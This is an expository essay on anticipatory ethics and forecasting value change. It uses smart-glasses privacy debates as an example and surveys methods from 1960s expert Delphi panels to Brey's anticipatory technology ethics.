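# Forecasting how technology will change values: anticipatory ethics and axiological futurism

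## What it means to forecast a change in values

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to work out, before a technology has spread, what moral questions it will raise. It covers emerging technologies, which are those still being researched, developed or first introduced. Axiological futurism studies how human values could change, whether or not technology is the cause. Its name comes from axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. The two fields overlap because a technology can change the standards by which people judge it. For example, someone may assess a new device by today's idea of privacy, while its future users may have a different idea.

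Camera glasses are an example. In 2013 Google released Glass, a head-worn computer with a camera, to selected users. Bars, cinemas and casinos banned it, and Google ended consumer sales in 2015, according to Social Media Today's *Negative sentiment threatens AI glasses push*. But in 2025 the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million of the AI glasses it makes with Meta, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). People still complained about covert filming. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that camera phones had once been controversial too, and that some "social learning" had to happen, according to Pero (2026) in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*.

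Bosworth's reply is a loose prediction about values, and it may be wrong. Less than three weeks later, Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore the glasses. In September, Meta added a line of glasses without cameras, which Holloway (2026), in *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds*, links to the same pressure. An assessor in 2013 could have seen that Glass conflicted with the privacy norms of the time, but would have needed different evidence to predict whether the public of 2025 or 2035 would mind.

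### Values, norms and attitudes

A value is something that people hold to be good or bad, such as privacy. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce with blame or praise, such as the expectation that people ask before filming strangers. A moral attitude is one person's disposition to approve or condemn something, such as a commuter's disgust at a man who records women on the platform. Each can change without the others. If everyone came to accept filming as long as a recording light was on, the norm would have changed even though people still valued privacy as much as before.

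In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher describes a value system as containing a list of goods and bads, a view of who counts morally, a ranking of these, and a view of the proper attitude towards them (to maximise a good, say, or to protect it). It can therefore change when people add or drop a good, widen or narrow the circle of beings who count, or reorder their priorities. The end of slavery widened the circle or made the ranking within it more equal, and fascism did the reverse. "Value change" here means a lasting shift of any of these kinds across a population, and a "value forecast" is a claim, tied to a date, about the direction, size or likelihood of such a shift.

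People can keep a value but change what they mean by it, which complicates forecasting. Kudina and Verbeek, in *Ethics from Within* (2019), studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people were giving privacy new meanings. A pollster who asked only whether privacy matters would probably miss this change, since most people would still say yes.

According to Danaher, moral change shows up in what individuals believe and do, and in what institutions promote. That suggests looking for it in surveys, behaviour and law, though each can be misleading.

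Surveys measure attitudes, and they show change only when researchers ask comparable people the same question over several years. A single poll is much less useful. For example, *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) cites the research firm Toluna's finding that about 72% of the public "hated" Glass over privacy in 2014. This figure doesn't show whether attitudes were changing, and "hated" could mean that people feared being filmed, didn't want to wear the device, or simply disliked Google.

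A deeper difficulty is that norms people rarely break stay tacit until something disrupts them. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra illustrates this by asking his students to write down the norms they follow in his class. They list punctuality, respectful listening and switching off phones, which are norms that people regularly break. So there may be no survey baseline for the norms that a new technology will disturb, because nobody thought to ask about them.

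Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it is easy to misread. Seven million sales of smart glasses reveal something about the buyers, but the privacy in question belongs mostly to the people in front of the wearers. Hindustan Times' *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses* reports that more than 70 advocacy organisations signed a letter of protest in April 2026, so purchases and objections were rising together. A forecaster who counted only one would get the wrong answer. Better behavioural evidence would be whether bystanders move away, complain, or ask the wearer to take the glasses off, and whether they still do so five years later.

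Law is the slowest of these indicators and usually the most durable, but a legal case can apply an existing norm without changing it. Paris prosecutors have opened an investigation into suspected sexual harassment with smart glasses, according to SIN's *META glasses* (2026). Harassment was an offence before the glasses existed, so the prosecutors are applying an old norm to a new device, and the case is, if anything, evidence that the norm still holds. A statute banning face-worn cameras in cafés, or a court ruling that nobody in a café can expect not to be filmed, would be stronger evidence of a shift.

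### Three separate tasks

Issue identification means finding where a new technology conflicts with values people accept now. It holds those values fixed and treats only the technology as uncertain. For example, SIN reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission questioned whether the glasses' small recording light gives bystanders enough notice.

Value forecasting also allows for changes in values. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding developed a scenario method for this purpose, and Brey (2012) cites their example in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that privacy may become a less important principle in a society where personal information is everywhere. This is a claim about what people will think, and it could be true even if they would be badly mistaken.

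The remaining task is to judge whether a predicted change would be good. A short essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, clearly separates this task from forecasting. It predicts that Spectacles, Snap's camera sunglasses, would raise considerably less ethical concern than Google Glass did. It leaves open whether people would be less concerned for morally relevant reasons or because of "a slippery slope of comfort with being monitored".

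Swierstra names two ways to get the judgement wrong. Moral presentism favours today's morals over those of the imagined future, which rules out the possibility that later generations will have learned something. Moral futurism defers to the future's morals, even though later generations may have forgotten something. In his example, critics in the 1950s expected the pill and the condom to loosen the rules of chastity and weaken the authority of men over women. Their forecast was largely right, but that did not vindicate their disapproval, and most people in the societies he describes now regard the change as emancipation.

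Swierstra advises using present and imagined morals to raise doubts about each other, and he thinks no fixed standard outside both is needed. This is a sensible way to reflect, but it offers limited help to a regulator who must approve or refuse a device by a deadline.

Brey explains why a good list of the ethical issues a technology raises is a poor forecast of the public debate about it. A serious moral problem may never become a public controversy because it sits inside a system that few people understand, and the public may quarrel over a technology because it has misunderstood what the technology does. An accurate forecast of the debate may therefore leave out the most important issues. Brey thinks ethicists should concentrate on the issues. Danaher argues that the forecast is also worth having, because even someone convinced that present values are correct needs to know how they might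 change, if only to protect them.

The methods divide roughly as follows.

| Method | Identifies issues by present values | Forecasts values | Judges the predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical technology assessment: a check against nine ethical issues, in dialogue with developers | Yes | No | No |
| Anticipatory technology ethics: forecasts of devices and uses, then ethical analysis | Yes | No | No |
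| NEST-ethics: a catalogue of arguments that recur in debates on new technology | Yes | The likely arguments, not the winner | No |
| Techno-ethical scenarios: staged stories in which technology and morality change each other | Yes | Yes, as plausible stories | Mostly left to the reader |
| Axiological futurism: a map of possible value systems and of routes between them | No | Yes, as possible routes | In a separate inquiry |
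| Expert surveys about future values | No | Yes | Only if the questions ask for it |
| Forecasts from opinion data | No | Yes, as numbers | No |
| Study of early users | In part | Modestly | No |

### The Collingridge dilemma

All of these methods are meant to provide early forecasts, and the usual reason for wanting them early comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In 1980 he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could still change it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

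The effects of a young technology are hard to foresee because it is still changing shape. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that these effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, deploy it widely and arrange their lives around it. But Brey (2017) observes in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* that once developers have spent billions on one version, its basic design is very hard to alter, and other technologies come to depend on it. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution that cars would cause.

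Collingridge was concerned with harmful consequences, and air pollution is harmful by the standards of 1908 as well as by ours. Value change makes the dilemma worse, because the standards for judging harm may change while regulators wait. If a regulator puts off a decision on camera glasses until their social effects are clear, people may have grown used to being filmed and make few complaints. It will then be difficult to tell whether the early fears were mistaken or whether living with the glasses wore down people's objections.

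The dilemma is easy to overstate, though. Some features stay easy to change, even if habits and expectations are harder. Meta used a software update to deal with users who had disabled the recording light, according to Hindustan Times. Forecasting is also only one possible response. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error and managing entrenchment. These remedies work even when forecasts are bad, so the case for forecasting values is strongest where they are unavailable or very expensive.

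### Hard and soft impacts

People who assess technology have traditionally looked for effects such as poisoning, explosions and pollution. Swierstra calls these hard impacts because they are quantifiable, nearly everyone agrees that they are harmful, and the technology causes them directly. If a pair of glasses overheats and burns the wearer, the injury has all three features, and the manufacturer is plainly responsible.

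Soft impacts are effects on norms, roles, identities and values. Suppose that people in cafés begin to talk more guardedly because any pair of glasses might be recording. This change is hard to quantify. Some will consider it harmful, and others will consider it polite. The glasses, their wearers and everyone else's reactions all contribute to it. Swierstra calls such effects "orphan impacts" because nobody is accountable for them.

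The distinction is one of degree, and an impact can be hard in one respect and soft in another. Researchers may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified organism will spread in the wild while the public disagrees about whether that would matter. Swierstra also regards the distinction as largely rhetorical, a way for policymakers and technology developers to mark off the effects for which they will accept responsibility. The line shifts as values change. Calling a product "unnatural" was once a clear criticism but now matters little to engineers, while sustainability has gone from an afterthought to a standard criterion.

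The standard calculation for hard impacts multiplies the chance of an event by the harm it would cause. Swierstra argues that this cannot work for soft impacts, which are gradual changes in practices such as nursing or raising children, and that narrative is the only way to anticipate them. This seems too strong. A story is probably the best way to convey what it would be like to live among camera glasses, but one can also forecast the share of people who will think it wrong to wear them in a café.

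### Point forecasts, probabilities and scenarios

A point forecast names a single outcome at a single date. Bosworth's remark about social learning would become one if he said that by the end of 2030, 60% of Irish adults will say in a named poll that it is acceptable to wear recording glasses in a café. We judge a point forecast by how close it is to the result, and by whether a simple rule such as "no change since the last poll" would have come closer. Opinion often moves slowly, so that rule can be hard to beat over a year or two.

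Forecasting that people will adopt a technology is different from forecasting that their values will change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has compared the present moment for smart glasses to the one when it seemed clear that flip phones would all become smartphones "in five years or whatever", as Hindustan Times quotes him. This is a forecast of adoption, and it could come true even if people resent the glasses they buy.

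A probability forecast attaches a chance to a defined event, such as a 70% chance that the share in the Irish poll will exceed half by the end of 2030. One result cannot refute it, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A good forecaster is calibrated over many forecasts (events given 70% happen about 70% of the time) and is willing to give probabilities well away from 50%. The Brier score is a common measure that rewards both. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, which averages 0.21 for a calibrated forecaster. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the gap is small, it takes many resolved questions to tell skill from luck, and questions about values resolve slowly.

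Another problem with forecasts about people is that people can react to them. Danaher notes that those who like the idea of a society without privacy can use a prediction of it to argue for looser norms, while those who hate the idea can organise against it. If a forecast fails because it alarmed people into action, it may still have been very useful.

A scenario describes one way things could go, usually without a probability. Danaher presents axiological futurism as scenario planning and does not claim to make precise predictions. According to Swierstra, readers can judge a scenario's plausibility against what is known about technical feasibility, human psychology and the practices involved. A scenario succeeds if it passes that test and makes people notice a norm or a choice they would otherwise have missed. A set of scenarios can also fail in hindsight, if none of them covered what actually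 happened.

This lenient standard can be abused in two ways. An author can make the set so wide that nothing could fall outside it. Readers can also mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one, although every added detail makes it less likely. A story with five independent steps, each 80% probable, has about a one in three chance of coming true in full.

The time span matters for every format of forecast. Brey considers foresight more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. The change in sexual morals that Swierstra describes took about half a century to reach its present form. A forecaster can reasonably hope to predict how attitudes to a particular device will change over five years, and perhaps which norms will develop around it. It would take much longer to find out whether people had come to value privacy less.

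## Asking experts about future values, from the 1960s on

In 1965 and 1966 a group of philosophers, economists and sociologists tried to work out how technology would change American values by the year 2000. Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher directed the project from the University of Pittsburgh's philosophy department, with money from the Carnegie Corporation and IBM, according to Fisher and Sosa's *Values and the Future, the Impact of Technological Change on American Values* (1971). Their book came out in 1969. The editors hoped to help steer social change in directions compatible with "our deepest values", as quoted in *Values and the Future*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason. They also admitted that nobody yet had even a settled vocabulary for recording what a person or group valued.

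Ikle (1971) argued in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values* that any social forecast reaching more than about three to five years ahead has to allow for changes in values. His example was abortion. Hungary legalised it in 1956, and the average birth rate over the next five years was more than a quarter lower than in the previous five. Someone planning housing or schools therefore needed to know whether legislators would come to accept abortion. Western countries had been relaxing their abortion laws for ten or fifteen years when Ikle wrote, and he asked his colleagues whether anyone could have predicted this change, which he called a "pertinent, though perhaps embarrassing question".

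The writer Alvin Toffler, who introduced the Pittsburgh book, thought this need would create a profession of "value impact forecasters". They would explain the moral choice a government or company was making when it opened a line of research, funded a project or released an invention. He expected that every corporation and agency would need them, but warned that a lack of data on values would hold the research back.

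The US Office of Naval Research paid for Westinghouse's *Potential Impacts of Cultural Change on the Navy in the 1970's* (1972), a digest of specialists' forecasts about American culture. Some of the forecasts conflicted, so a naval planner could have found expert support for opposing policies. Charles Reich claimed that a revolution in values was spreading among the young and that force could not stop it. In the next entry, Herman Kahn expected the 1970s to bring a counter-reformation, with fundamentalist religion as an early sign of a return to traditional values.

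### Rescher's questionnaire

Rescher argued for asking experts largely by ruling out the alternatives. *The Future as an Object of Research* considers three ways to predict human affairs: extending past trends, building a mathematical model, and consulting people who know the subject. Rescher thought that technology was changing too fast for trends to be reliable, and nobody had a working model of social change, so only the experts were left. He believed they could recognise "nascent causes", influences that have only begun to operate and are still hidden by larger ones. But he conceded in the same paper that the tools for predicting value change were "sadly lacking". His argument gives a reason to prefer experts to the alternatives available in 1967, but it doesn't show that they are good at forecasting values.

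Rescher also tried to define the changes in values that they would be forecasting. His chapter on value change argued that someone who really holds a value is prepared to spend time, money or effort on it, or at least to speak up for it. Social pressure often changes how much people do for a value without persuading them to give it up. He therefore distinguished acquiring or abandoning a value from giving it more or less emphasis, changing its rank, or applying a different standard to it. These distinctions are useful because a decline in patriotism, for example, could mean that fewer Americans are patriots or that the patriots do less for their country. The reviewer complained, however, that Rescher supplied no technique for measuring such changes.

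A separate chapter reported a questionnaire about American values in 2000. From the answers Rescher compiled a list of values that he expected to change under severe strain. The reviewer's comments imply that it divides as follows:

| Expected to gain importance | Expected to lose importance |
|---|---|
| Humanitarianism and internationalism | Patriotism and chauvinism |
| Intellectual virtues | Domestic virtues |
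| Reasonableness and rationality | Responsibility and accountability |
| Civic virtues | Independence |
| Group acceptance | Self-reliance and self-sufficiency |
| Social welfare | Economic security |
| Social accountability | Property rights and personal liberty |
| Public service | Faith in progress |
| Aesthetic values | Optimism about solving human problems |

The reviewer does not report who answered the questionnaire, how many people answered, or how much they agreed. The list could therefore reflect a broad consensus or the average of two groups that disagreed.

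The choice of which values to forecast was a matter of opinion. Ikle pointed out that forecasters tend to pick the trends that worry them at the time. Another group of American experts working at nearly the same time, the Commission on the Year 2000, drew up a different list of values and rights. Its discussions appeared in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Rescher (1967) noticed in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* that the list emphasised social values and abilities and left out aesthetic values and the traditional virtues of character.

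### The list against later surveys

Checking Rescher's list requires comparable surveys from the 1960s and from about 2000. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) provides the best early baseline. Pollsters asked national samples in 1968 and 1971 to rank 18 goals in life and 18 ways of behaving, such as being independent or responsible. They repeated only the 18 goals in 1974 and 1981. The series ends nineteen years before 2000, and it includes only two surveys on the personal virtues that make up much of Rescher's list.

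The large survey series have the opposite problem, because their relevant questions started too late. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, includes a question about how proud people are of their nationality, which is a fair match for patriotism. Since 1986, the General Social Survey of American adults has included a question about which traits children most need to learn, including obedience and thinking for oneself. This is a looser match for independence, since parents may want different things for their children than for themselves. Neither question covers the years between 1969 and the 1980s, so the answers can't settle whether Rescher's direction was right over the whole period.

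The forecast that faith in progress would decline has the most suggestive evidence against it. *Public Attitudes About S&T in General* reports that in six annual surveys beginning in 2001, between 85% and 90% of Americans agreed that developments in science had helped make society better. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse of faith in progress, though the figure may have been even higher in 1965, or people may have been grateful for past discoveries but gloomy about future ones. The National Science Board reports that in the 2003 survey in the same series, 63% thought scientific research paid too little attention to society's moral values. A forecast of growing unease about the direction of science, instead of declining faith in it, might have been more accurate.

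Later experts seemed to contradict earlier ones on individualism. The reviewer understood Rescher's list to mean that individualism would lose ground. In the early 1980s Burris, in *Value Shifts and Management Training Needs Forecasts for 1990*, compared fourteen studies of how values would change during the decade, including her own survey of managers. Together they pointed to a stronger trend towards individualism. The two groups may have meant different things by the word, though, so they could both be right. The studies Burris compared were concerned with personal growth and interesting work, whereas Rescher's list concerned self-reliance and property.

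Several other items are too vague to score. "Intellectual virtues" and "civic virtues" could each cover a dozen survey questions with conflicting trends. "Social accountability" is supposed to rise while "responsibility and accountability" falls, but a pollster would struggle to write a question that measured only one of them. The entry for property rights also includes personal liberty, although support for free speech can rise while support for private property falls. Rescher also didn't specify how much each value would change, so a drop of two percentage points would count as much as a drop of forty.

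Forecasts of technology from the same period are easier to check, though still not very easy. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed an assessment of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast for 2000. A panel of eight experts scored each one on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to the version of the review published under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy. It also notes that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that no contemporary poll exists for comparison. Judges can have trouble deciding whether a new way of keeping fit has arrived, and they will have much more trouble deciding whether a forecast about a value such as reasonableness has come true.

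### Helmer's simulation

The Pittsburgh group also tried acting out the future. The RAND researcher Olaf Helmer designed a workshop for a conference in September 1966 that would imitate social planning and lead to a "moral evaluation of alternative futures", in the words of RAND's summary of Helmer-Hirschberg (1966), in *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values*. (RAND, an American policy research institute, lists him under his full surname.)

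The exercise began with twenty developments that seemed likely by 2000, including household robots, weather control, personality-control drugs and 100-year lifespans. Two teams of planners decided how much money and effort to put into speeding up each one. One team had to maximise national income and the other to enhance human freedom. Other participants then played people living in 2000 and judged the resulting worlds.

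The two teams produced surprisingly similar plans. Reason's reviewer blamed the participants, who came from IBM, RAND, the National Science Foundation and similar places and so shared most of their values, whatever goal they were assigned. The plans may also have been similar because the same technologies serve both goals. Automation, for example, could raise national income and free people from dull work. To separate the two explanations, Helmer would have had to run the game again with planners from very different backgrounds.

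The judges' results are harder to interpret. Those playing teenagers, the poor and the elderly preferred the freer world more often than those playing housewives, the employed middle class and the cultural elite. This shows what professionals in 1966 imagined a poor person would want in 2000. Recruiting actual poor people would have been better, but in 1966 they too would have had no experience of the robots or the drugs.

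### How the Delphi method works

The workshop drew on Delphi, another technique that Helmer had helped to develop at RAND, which collects expert opinion without bringing the experts together. Its inventors worried that in a meeting people defer to a persuasive speaker, follow the majority, or refuse to abandon a position they have taken in public. So the experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts can then revise their own.

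For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The experts sat on six panels, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

The panel on scientific breakthroughs first named inventions that the world needed and could achieve within fifty years, and the organisers reduced the suggestions to 49 items. In the second round, each expert gave the probability that an item would arrive in each of several periods. From these numbers the organisers calculated the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of having arrived. They then found the median of these years (the middle answer) and the quartiles (the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters). For reliable weather forecasts, the median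 was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

That counted as reasonable agreement, so in the third round the organisers announced it and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. On 17 items where opinions were further apart, they reported the state of opinion, reworded some of the questions, and asked the outliers for their reasons. The fourth round repeated this for the items still in dispute.

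Between the second and third rounds, the median date for the widespread use of personality-control drugs moved from 2050 to 2000, but the organisers had also reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had narrowed the spread of answers, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians. This is a serious problem for using Delphi to ask about values, because a question about "freedom" or "privacy" is much more open to interpretation than one about weather forecasts.

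The numbers in the following example are invented. Seven experts estimate what percentage of Irish adults in 2030 will find it acceptable to wear recording glasses in a café.

| Round | Answers (%) | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30, 35, 40, 55, 60, 80 | 40 | 30 and 60 |
| 2 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 75 | 45 | 35 and 55 |

After the first round, the organisers send everyone the median and quartiles. They also pass on, without names, the reasons behind the extreme answers. The expert who said 20% expects harassment cases to turn the public against the glasses, and the one who said 80% thinks people will get used to them, as they did to camera phones. Most experts then move their estimates towards the middle, and the gap between the quartiles shrinks from 30 points to 20.

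Suppose the 2030 poll finds 32%. The first median was off by 8 points and the second by 13, and only the first round's quartiles enclosed the right answer. The experts came to agree more but became less accurate, and nobody could have known this from the second round before the poll. With different invented numbers, the revision could have improved the forecast, so agreement alone is poor evidence that a Delphi forecast is right.

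### Sackman's critique and the case for the defence

By the early 1970s researchers had published hundreds of Delphi studies, including some on attitudes and values. RAND, which had invented the method, then published a severe critique of it, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and judged the method by the professional standards for opinion questionnaires and experiments on people. He found that organisers had no consistent way of choosing experts, that their questions were often vague, and that they encouraged snap judgements on complicated issues. He described the agreement they reported as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also cited considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers.

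Sackman's most important objection was that organisers rarely tied their questions to an outside result that could prove the panel wrong. This objection is especially strong for forecasts about values. People can eventually check whether reliable weather forecasts have arrived, but a panel that predicts a rise in "civic virtues" has not specified a result to check. Sackman recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

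He acknowledged that he had not surveyed every application of Delphi, and that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not compare Delphi with other forecasting techniques, such as scenarios or extending trends.

That last omission leaves room for the defence that Gordon and Helmer had made ten years earlier. They conceded that Delphi was not very reliable, that ambiguous questions affected the results, that expertise was hard to assess and that the method could not anticipate the unexpected. But they thought these objections counted even more heavily against the casual guesses that planners would otherwise use. Their reply is reasonable if the only alternative to Delphi is a guess, but weaker if the planner could, as Sackman proposed, hire someone to design a better questionnaire.

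According to Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, some futurists rejected accuracy as the standard for their work because they wanted to show people which futures to pursue and which to prevent. But a median and quartiles look like an estimate of what will happen, and clients will probably treat them as one.

Researchers could have tested both Gordon and Helmer's claim and Sackman's doubts fairly cheaply. They could have asked one group of experts for a single independent estimate of some future survey results, taken another through several rounds of Delphi, and compared both groups' forecasts with those of laypeople and a simple projection of past trends. The later survey would have shown which forecast was closest. Social scientists have since run forecasting tournaments that score entrants in much this way, though over months rather than the three decades the Pittsburgh group had in mind.

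## Ethical checklists and anticipatory technology ethics

*The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)* (Palm and Hansson, 2006) proposes a method for people who doubt that anyone can forecast well more than thirty years ahead, as the Pittsburgh experts tried to do. An ethicist joins a technology project early and keeps talking to the developers, from the first research to the technology's effects on society. The aim is to notice adverse effects while the developers can still do something about them.

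Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey (2015), in *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment*, describe the ethicist as a sparring partner. Palm and Hansson disclaimed any "crystal ball ambitions", and the ethicist works mainly from what people already know about the technology, which keeps the assessment cheap. A company building a patient-monitoring system, for example, would discuss the cameras with an ethicist when choosing them, when nurses tried the prototype, and after hospitals had installed the system. If managers began using the recordings to check how long nurses spent on breaks, the ethicist could raise this at the next meeting, whereas a single assessment at the design stage could easily have missed it.

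This still involves forecasting. The adverse effects of an unfinished technology are in the future, so identifying one means making a prediction, if only a short-range one. According to Brey, eTA also draws on studies in technology assessment, an older field that examines the effects of new technologies on industry, the environment and society. If those studies contain bad forecasts, eTA inherits them.

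### Nine items

To make sure that the conversation covers the main ethical issues, Palm and Hansson suggest a checklist:

1. How people spread and use information
2. "Control, influence and power"
3. Changes in how people meet and keep in touch
4. Privacy
5. Whether the technology is sustainable
6. Effects on human reproduction
7. "Gender, minorities and justice"
8. Relations between countries
9. "Impact on human values"

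The checklists were meant to avoid committing the assessor to any particular moral theory, and most of the items are subjects to discuss rather than standards to meet. The item "privacy", for example, doesn't specify how much privacy is enough, so the people involved in each project have to work that out.

The ninth item is ambiguous about whether assessors should forecast value change. An assessor could use it to ask whether a technology threatens something people value now, as a washing robot might threaten a patient's dignity, or whether patients in twenty years will still find it undignified to be washed by a robot. Palm and Hansson seem to have meant the first question, since they aimed to identify adverse effects and were reluctant to predict. But according to Nielsen and colleagues, they agreed with the philosopher Armin Grunwald that a moral framework has to develop "hand in hand"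 with the technology, so they evidently expected standards to change during a project. An assessor who wanted to know how far or how soon views of dignity would change would still need a separate forecasting method.

Brey complains that eTA is generally vague, because Palm and Hansson do not specify what the assessor should learn from developers, how to learn it, or how to use it in an ethical analysis. He also thinks that nine items are too few, and that the list omits autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice. This is a little harsh, because the list includes "Gender, minorities and justice", but an assessor could work through all nine items without considering informed consent.

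Palm's later work shows how much an assessor has to add to the headings. The later essays in her thesis, *The Ethics of Workspace Surveillance*, examine just two of the nine, privacy and "control, influence and power", in relation to monitoring at work. In *An interactive ethical assessment of surveillance‐capable software within the home‐help service sector*, Palm (2013) then studied one use of such technology. She concluded that employees' acceptance depended significantly on whether they were aware of the surveillance, had enough relevant information about it and could influence how it was done. This finding is more useful to a forecaster than the word "privacy", because these conditions could change, and workers' attitudes could change with them. But people sometimes accept what they think they cannot prevent, so acceptance is weak evidence that their values have changed.

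### Ethical impact assessment and ETICA

*A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (Wright, 2010) gives developers and policymakers a longer list of ethical issues, with questions to answer about them. Wright organises the list around four principles from medical ethics (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and adds a section on privacy and data protection. Under universal service, for example, he asks whether a project will be available to all citizens and whether people without computer skills will get training. Developers consult stakeholders through workshops and surveys to answer the questions.

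Unlike Palm and Hansson, Wright wants assessors to imagine how people might use a technology later, including as a component of a larger system. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, objects that Wright never explains where this knowledge of the future comes from. Wright apparently assumes that the participants already have it. Brey thinks the method suits a project with a finished specification and a known setting, such as a new online tax service, better than a technology that is still in the laboratory. That seems right, since nobody can say whether training will be available to users before anyone is using the technology.

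The ETICA project, which studied emerging information and communication technologies, put more work into forecasting. Brey considered its method possibly the most elaborate to date. Ideally the researchers would have carried out their own futures studies, but their resources were limited, so they mostly extracted ethical issues from existing government documents, research reports, journal articles and companies' published visions. They also used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to find technologies and ethical concepts that tended to appear together in a database of texts on ethics. If responsibility comes up unusually often in papers about robots, for example, it becomes a candidate issue for robots.

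The researchers put the results into a matrix of normative issues, which matched each technology and its expected devices and uses with the ethical issues they raised. The analysis of robots covered particular uses, such as household servants, companions and soldiers. It also covered problems common to many robots, such as the privacy of anyone within range of their sensors. The researchers then evaluated the issues, ranked them and made recommendations to policymakers.

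ETICA's researchers assumed that the overall discussion of future technologies gave as reliable an understanding of the future as anyone could achieve. Brey doubts this because many of the texts came from ethics and computer science journals, and most of those used no method from futures research. He would have preferred the project to examine predictions critically before relying on them, though he grants that it did check some. He also found that much of the ethical analysis concerned a technology's general properties and described few devices in detail.

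Combining many sources reduces error when the sources err independently. But people who write about the ethics of robots read one another's papers, so they may well share mistakes. Bibliometrics is also limited as a way to study value change, because it can only find moral concerns about a technology that scholars have already published.

### Anticipatory technology ethics

Brey designed anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) to improve on all of these methods. He considers two ways for an ethicist to deal with an uncertain future. The first is to discuss only the issues that a technology will raise however it develops. For example, people knew early on that any form of nuclear power would leave radioactive waste. This approach is fairly reliable, but it misses every problem that depends on a particular device or use. The second is to forecast the devices and uses and analyse those as well.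 Brey prefers forecasting because it identifies many more issues, and he accepts that some forecasts will be wrong.

ATE divides the work into three levels.

| Level | What the ethicist examines | Main source of forecasts | Examples from Brey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Features common to nearly everything that comes out of it | Engineers | Genetic engineering alters DNA |
| Artifact | A type of device or procedure, across most of its uses | Existing forecasts, then expert surveys and discussions | Smartphones can reveal where their owners are |
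| Application | A particular purpose, user or setting | Existing forecasts, then expert surveys and discussions | IVF for older women |

For a technology or an artifact, the ethicist asks whether it is controversial in itself, whether it has consequences that are hard to avoid, and whether it creates a foreseeable risk. For example, a video game that degrades people is controversial in itself, and a petrol car emits greenhouse gases on almost any journey. For an application, the ethicist asks whether the purpose is acceptable and whether the use could harm the user or anyone else.

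The application level is likely to produce the longest list of ethical problems. Brey was responding to the philosopher James Moor, who argued that ethical problems multiply as a technology spreads, because there are more users, more kinds of device and more uses for them. Brey also warns against assuming that the most general problems are the most important. For example, any ethical problems with splitting atoms in itself probably matter less than those raised by nuclear weapons.

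Brey thinks engineers can usually supply everything the ethicist needs at the technology level. Devices and uses are harder to foresee, so he recommends consulting a wider range of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists. Ethicists can also take ideas from company documents or even science fiction, as long as somebody checks that they are feasible. If these sources are not enough, ethicists should conduct their own futures study. Ideally, they end up with a forecast of devices and uses in healthcare, transport, defence and other areas, with expected dates.

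This ideal is hard to meet. Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 proved accurate, so an ethicist who relied on a similar list would have wasted much of the work. Sackman's objections to Delphi also apply to Brey's expert surveys. ATE is partly protected against bad forecasts, because an error about one device does not invalidate the analysis of the underlying technology.

### From a value to an ethical issue

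The ethicist then compares the descriptions of the technology, the devices and their uses with a list of values. This requires what Brey calls operationalisation, which means stating the real-world conditions under which people have or lack what they value. For example, he defines information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself, so the condition is that people can control who sees that information. For each forecast system, the ethicist asks whether the people it records are likely to have that control, and lists privacy as an issue if there is a significant chance that they won't.

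An ethicist's findings depend on the definition of privacy, and people can give privacy new meanings in response to a device, as they did with Google Glass. Suppose that people in 2040 use the word mainly for freedom from being judged by machines, and don't much mind who holds their data. An ethicist using Brey's definition would report a serious privacy problem where those people saw none, and might miss the one that bothered them.

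Brey's list of values has four families:

- **Harms and risks** covers injury, pain, psychological harm, damage to human capabilities, and harm to the environment and society.
- **Rights** covers freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property and other human rights, along with animal rights and welfare.
- **Justice** covers the distribution of goods and risks, discrimination, social inclusion, and fairness between generations and between the global North and South.
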